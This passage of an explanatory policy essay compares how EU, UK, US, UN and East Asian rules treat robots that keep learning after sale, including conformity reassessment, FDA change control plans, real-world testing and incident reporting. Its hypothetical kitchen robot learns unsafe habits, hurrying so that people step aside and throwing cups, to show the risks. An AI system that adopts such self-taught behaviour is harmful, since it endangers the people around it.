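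### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act has more detailed rules for systems that continue to learn. Makers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations (feedback loops). The kitchen robot could create such a loop by hurrying so often that people get out of its way, then recording each clear hallway as evidence that hurrying is safe. The Act also requires a risk-management process that reduces the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, to a level the maker judges acceptable.

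Until this summer, these rules were due to apply directly to machinery with high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A of the Act's list of product laws to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy, and its duties on logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

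| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have an AI "sandbox", a supervised setting for developing and testing AI |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from products |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in products, and the deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |

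A robot sold in March 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving machines, but nobody has yet written the more detailed rules. Even in 2028, the detailed rules will cover only high-risk AI, and AI in machinery is high-risk only if an outside body has to assess the product, so the walking policy could again fall outside them. The European Union has specified that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its purpose is convenience. That makes it easier to meet one of the two conditions for being high-risk, but it does not create a duty to use an outside assessor, which is the other condition.

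Industry welcomed the change. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year by avoiding a second assessment. The group complained that medical device makers still had overlapping duties. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* also says that a manufacturer will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

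Removing duplicate paperwork need not make robots more dangerous, and one assessor who understands both the motors and the learning may do better than two who each understand only one. The effect on safety depends on the requirements the Commission writes. If they barely cover learning after sale, the change will save manufacturers money by removing a safeguard. The Commission must ensure protection consistent with the AI Act, so critics will at least have a standard to judge the requirements against.

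### When does learning make a new machine?

A maker may want to assess a robot once and let it learn for years. The AI Act normally requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. When a system continues to learn, however, its changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the original assessment.

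The Commission does not have to copy that exception into the Machinery Regulation, which has its own test. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires significant new protection. The new protection must involve guards or protective devices that require changing the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

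Suppose the kitchen robot's documentation allows it to vary its walking speed between 0.2 and 0.5 metres per second, with a fixed limit of 0.3 when it carries an open pan. Speeding up from 0.25 to 0.4 with an empty basket is then a planned change. If the robot learns to throw cups to a waiting adult, that change is unplanned and has probably created a new hazard. Whether it is a substantial modification depends on what protection the hazard requires. A dangerous new behaviour might not count as one if the maker could remove it without adding a protective device.

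It is also unclear who would have to arrange the new assessment. According to the preamble, this falls to the person who carries out a substantial modification. That is the father if he installs unofficial software, but there may be no such person if the robot modifies itself overnight. The maker remains the obvious candidate because it chose to sell a machine that modifies itself, but the text was clearly written with human modifiers in mind.

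The maker could try to avoid the problem by describing the planned changes so broadly that nearly any change would look foreseen, for example by stating in the file that the robot "may improve its performance of household tasks". A good assessor should reject such a description, since nobody can assess the hazards of an unspecified improvement. Neither EU law sets out in detail how precise the description must be.

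### Approving changes in advance

American medical device law has more developed rules for changes after release. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit legal power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without filing a new application for each one. According to the FDA's guidance for AI, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

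Suppose the company also sells a medical robot that steadies patients while they relearn to walk. The company's plan might allow the robot to adjust its supporting force to each patient within a stated range. The testing protocol might block any new version that catches simulated falls less reliably than the approved version. If the company later wanted the robot to lift patients out of bed, it would need to go back to the FDA, because that is a different use.

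The guidance asks makers to state whether changes will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device, so in principle an approved device could learn in the field and differ from one patient to the next. This is probably the closest thing to permission for learning after release. However, it covers only the changes described in the plan, and a maker can't write that plan without being able to say what the robot might learn.

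Vehicle regulators have been more cautious. In 2021, those working through the United Nations reached a preliminary consensus against letting vehicles learn while in use. Many countries that use UN rules approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, and cars that each learned to drive differently would soon stop matching the approved type.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a carmaker to assess, before releasing a software update, whether it affects anything that the authority approved, and to return to the authority if the approval no longer covers it. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed draft global rules for automated driving. These rely on a documented argument that the system is safe, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use. Regulators can use that monitoring to check whether the original safety argument still holds, but collecting evidence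 from cars on the road is very different from letting each car modify its own driving behaviour.

Gated updates fit both systems fairly well. An advantage of the FDA's approach is that the regulator settles the rules for an update before the company is in a hurry to release it. But if the regulator misses a flaw in the plan, the company can release many bad updates without asking again. The UN approach reduces this risk.

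### Trying the robot in real homes

Before selling the robot, the maker may want to test it with families. The Digital Omnibus allows, but does not require, member states to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery. Germany would have to adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The maker would then need to agree on a testing plan with the national authority.

The framework must include many of the conditions that the AI Act sets for other real-world tests. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. People who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection, and qualified people must oversee the test. The test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months, though the maker can extend it by another six.

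The European Union's list of conditions for testing machinery omits the Act's usual condition that it must be possible to reverse and disregard the AI system's decisions. That condition makes sense for a program that ranks job applicants, but a robot's collision can't be undone. Dropping the condition may have been realistic, but replacing it with a limit on the force the robot can use would have been better. A member state could still put such a limit in its own framework.

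The consent rules protect people who take part in the test. A neighbour who visits the family may not count as a participant, even though the robot could run into her too. The authority could therefore require the family to pause the robot when visitors arrive.

A test this short can't reveal rare injuries. Twenty robots working eight hours a day for six months operate for a total of about 29,000 hours. By the rule of three, a test without a serious injury then rules out only rates above about one per 9,700 hours. Doubling the test's length lowers that limit to about one per 19,500 hours, still far too frequent for a product in a million homes.

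The tests are also supposed to show whether the AI meets the AI Act's requirements. They do not give the maker general permission to sell an experimental robot to find out what it learns. The maker might prefer a sandbox, where it can develop and train the system under an authority's supervision. But for machinery, the sandbox rules apply only once the AI requirements have become part of the Machinery Regulation, which could take until August 2028.

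### Reporting what goes wrong

If the robot injures someone after the sale, the maker may have to report the injury under several rules. Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker that has reason to believe its product does not meet the requirements must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the product also endangers people, the maker must inform the authorities at once.

This duty depends on the maker recognising that something is wrong with the product. After the scald, the company might insist that the robot met every requirement and that the guest moved her chair unexpectedly. The EU's general product safety rules are harder to avoid, because makers must report accidents in which a consumer product causes death or serious harm. The AI Act sets firmer deadlines for high-risk systems. A provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10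 days if someone has died. The Commission's new machinery requirements must reflect those reporting rules by August 2028.

None of these duties would produce a record like Waymo's. Authorities would learn about serious injuries, but not how many hours the robots had worked near people, and they might not hear about near misses. For a learning robot, a useful report would also identify the version involved and any other robots with the same behavior. Authorities need this information within hours, because if one robot has learned to throw cups, 10,000 others may have learned it too.

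### Britain, the United States and East Asia

Robots sold in Northern Ireland face different rules from those sold in Great Britain. In a memorandum on the Digital Omnibus, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) notes that the Machinery Regulation falls under the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU product law in force in Northern Ireland. Great Britain's machinery regulations date from 2008 and follow the old EU directive, so they have no special category for self-evolving safety systems. Under a separate law, self-driving cars need government authorisation before they may drive themselves.

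In the United States, a company can generally sell a home robot without first getting federal approval. Under consumer safety law, it must report within 24 hours once it has information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving. Learning in the field is legal for most consumer robots because no rule forbids it, but a maker that allows it risks regulatory action or a lawsuit if it fails to notice that a robot has learned a dangerous behavior.

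Since February 2025, carmakers in China have had to file software updates with the authorities before sending them out, and some changes to automated driving need further approval. These rules leave little room for a car to update its own driving overnight, but they do not apply to home robots.

Japan and South Korea have rules for robots that use pavements. Since April 2023, Japan has allowed small, remotely supervised delivery robots to travel at up to 6 kilometres per hour if the operator notifies the authorities. South Korea requires a safety certificate for outdoor robots, which may weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at up to 15 kilometres per hour. Such limits suit learning machines because an inspector can check them without understanding how the machine makes decisions. Japan's speed limit offers real protection, but South Korea's weight limit offers much less because a 500-kilogram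 robot could badly injure someone even at walking pace.

### The missing standards

Laws usually set goals, such as "stable enough", and leave the tests to engineering standards. A product that follows a European "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until the harmonised standards are published, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards. To limit their liability, they must also take account of the latest science and technology.

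The available standards fit the kitchen robot badly. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published new editions of its main standards for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2, but these are for workplaces, where an employer can train staff and mark out the floor. ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, dates from 2014, and a revision covering service robots more widely was still a draft in early 2025. ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance, was also a draft that year. It will matter for humanoids in factories, but it isn't designed for homes, where a robot may be near untrained people such as toddlers.

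Even a finished standard for legged robots would not be enough, because a robot may teach itself a new way to walk after passing the test. Learning robots also need a standard for updates, which could include Nguyen and colleagues' proposed rule against losing safety skills. No published ISO robot standard yet includes a test for that rule that a notified body could apply.

### Does anyone license open-ended learning?

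No regulator described here will approve a robot for open-ended learning among the public. The FDA can approve changes that the maker has described. The EU allows a machine to evolve within its task and space if the changes it makes to itself cannot make it hazardous. UN vehicle regulators were inclined to oppose any learning in the field. Open-ended learning is possible mainly where products don't need approval, as with most home robots in the United States.

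Manufacturers can fairly complain that the EU's position is hard to follow, because they must foresee how a machine will evolve and prevent any dangerous change, with no agreed test for either. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to argue that its robot complies, but a small one may stop its robot from learning or sell it outside the EU. Stopping the kitchen robot from learning might be right, but it would be a pity if the same uncertainty kept a company from letting a light, weak toy learn new tricks.

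Critics who want stricter rules, such as the Loughborough researchers who studied home care robots, also have a good case. The EU's regulation covers some of what they ask for, but a maker can avoid outside assessment of the most dangerous kind of learning by keeping that learning out of the safety system.

The European Union could fix this without a new law, because the Commission can add categories to the list of machinery that requires a notified body. To qualify, a category must present a serious risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. A strong humanoid that changes how it moves around people in their homes appears to meet both of those. Any member state worried about the omission can tell the Commission, which must then assess the category immediately.
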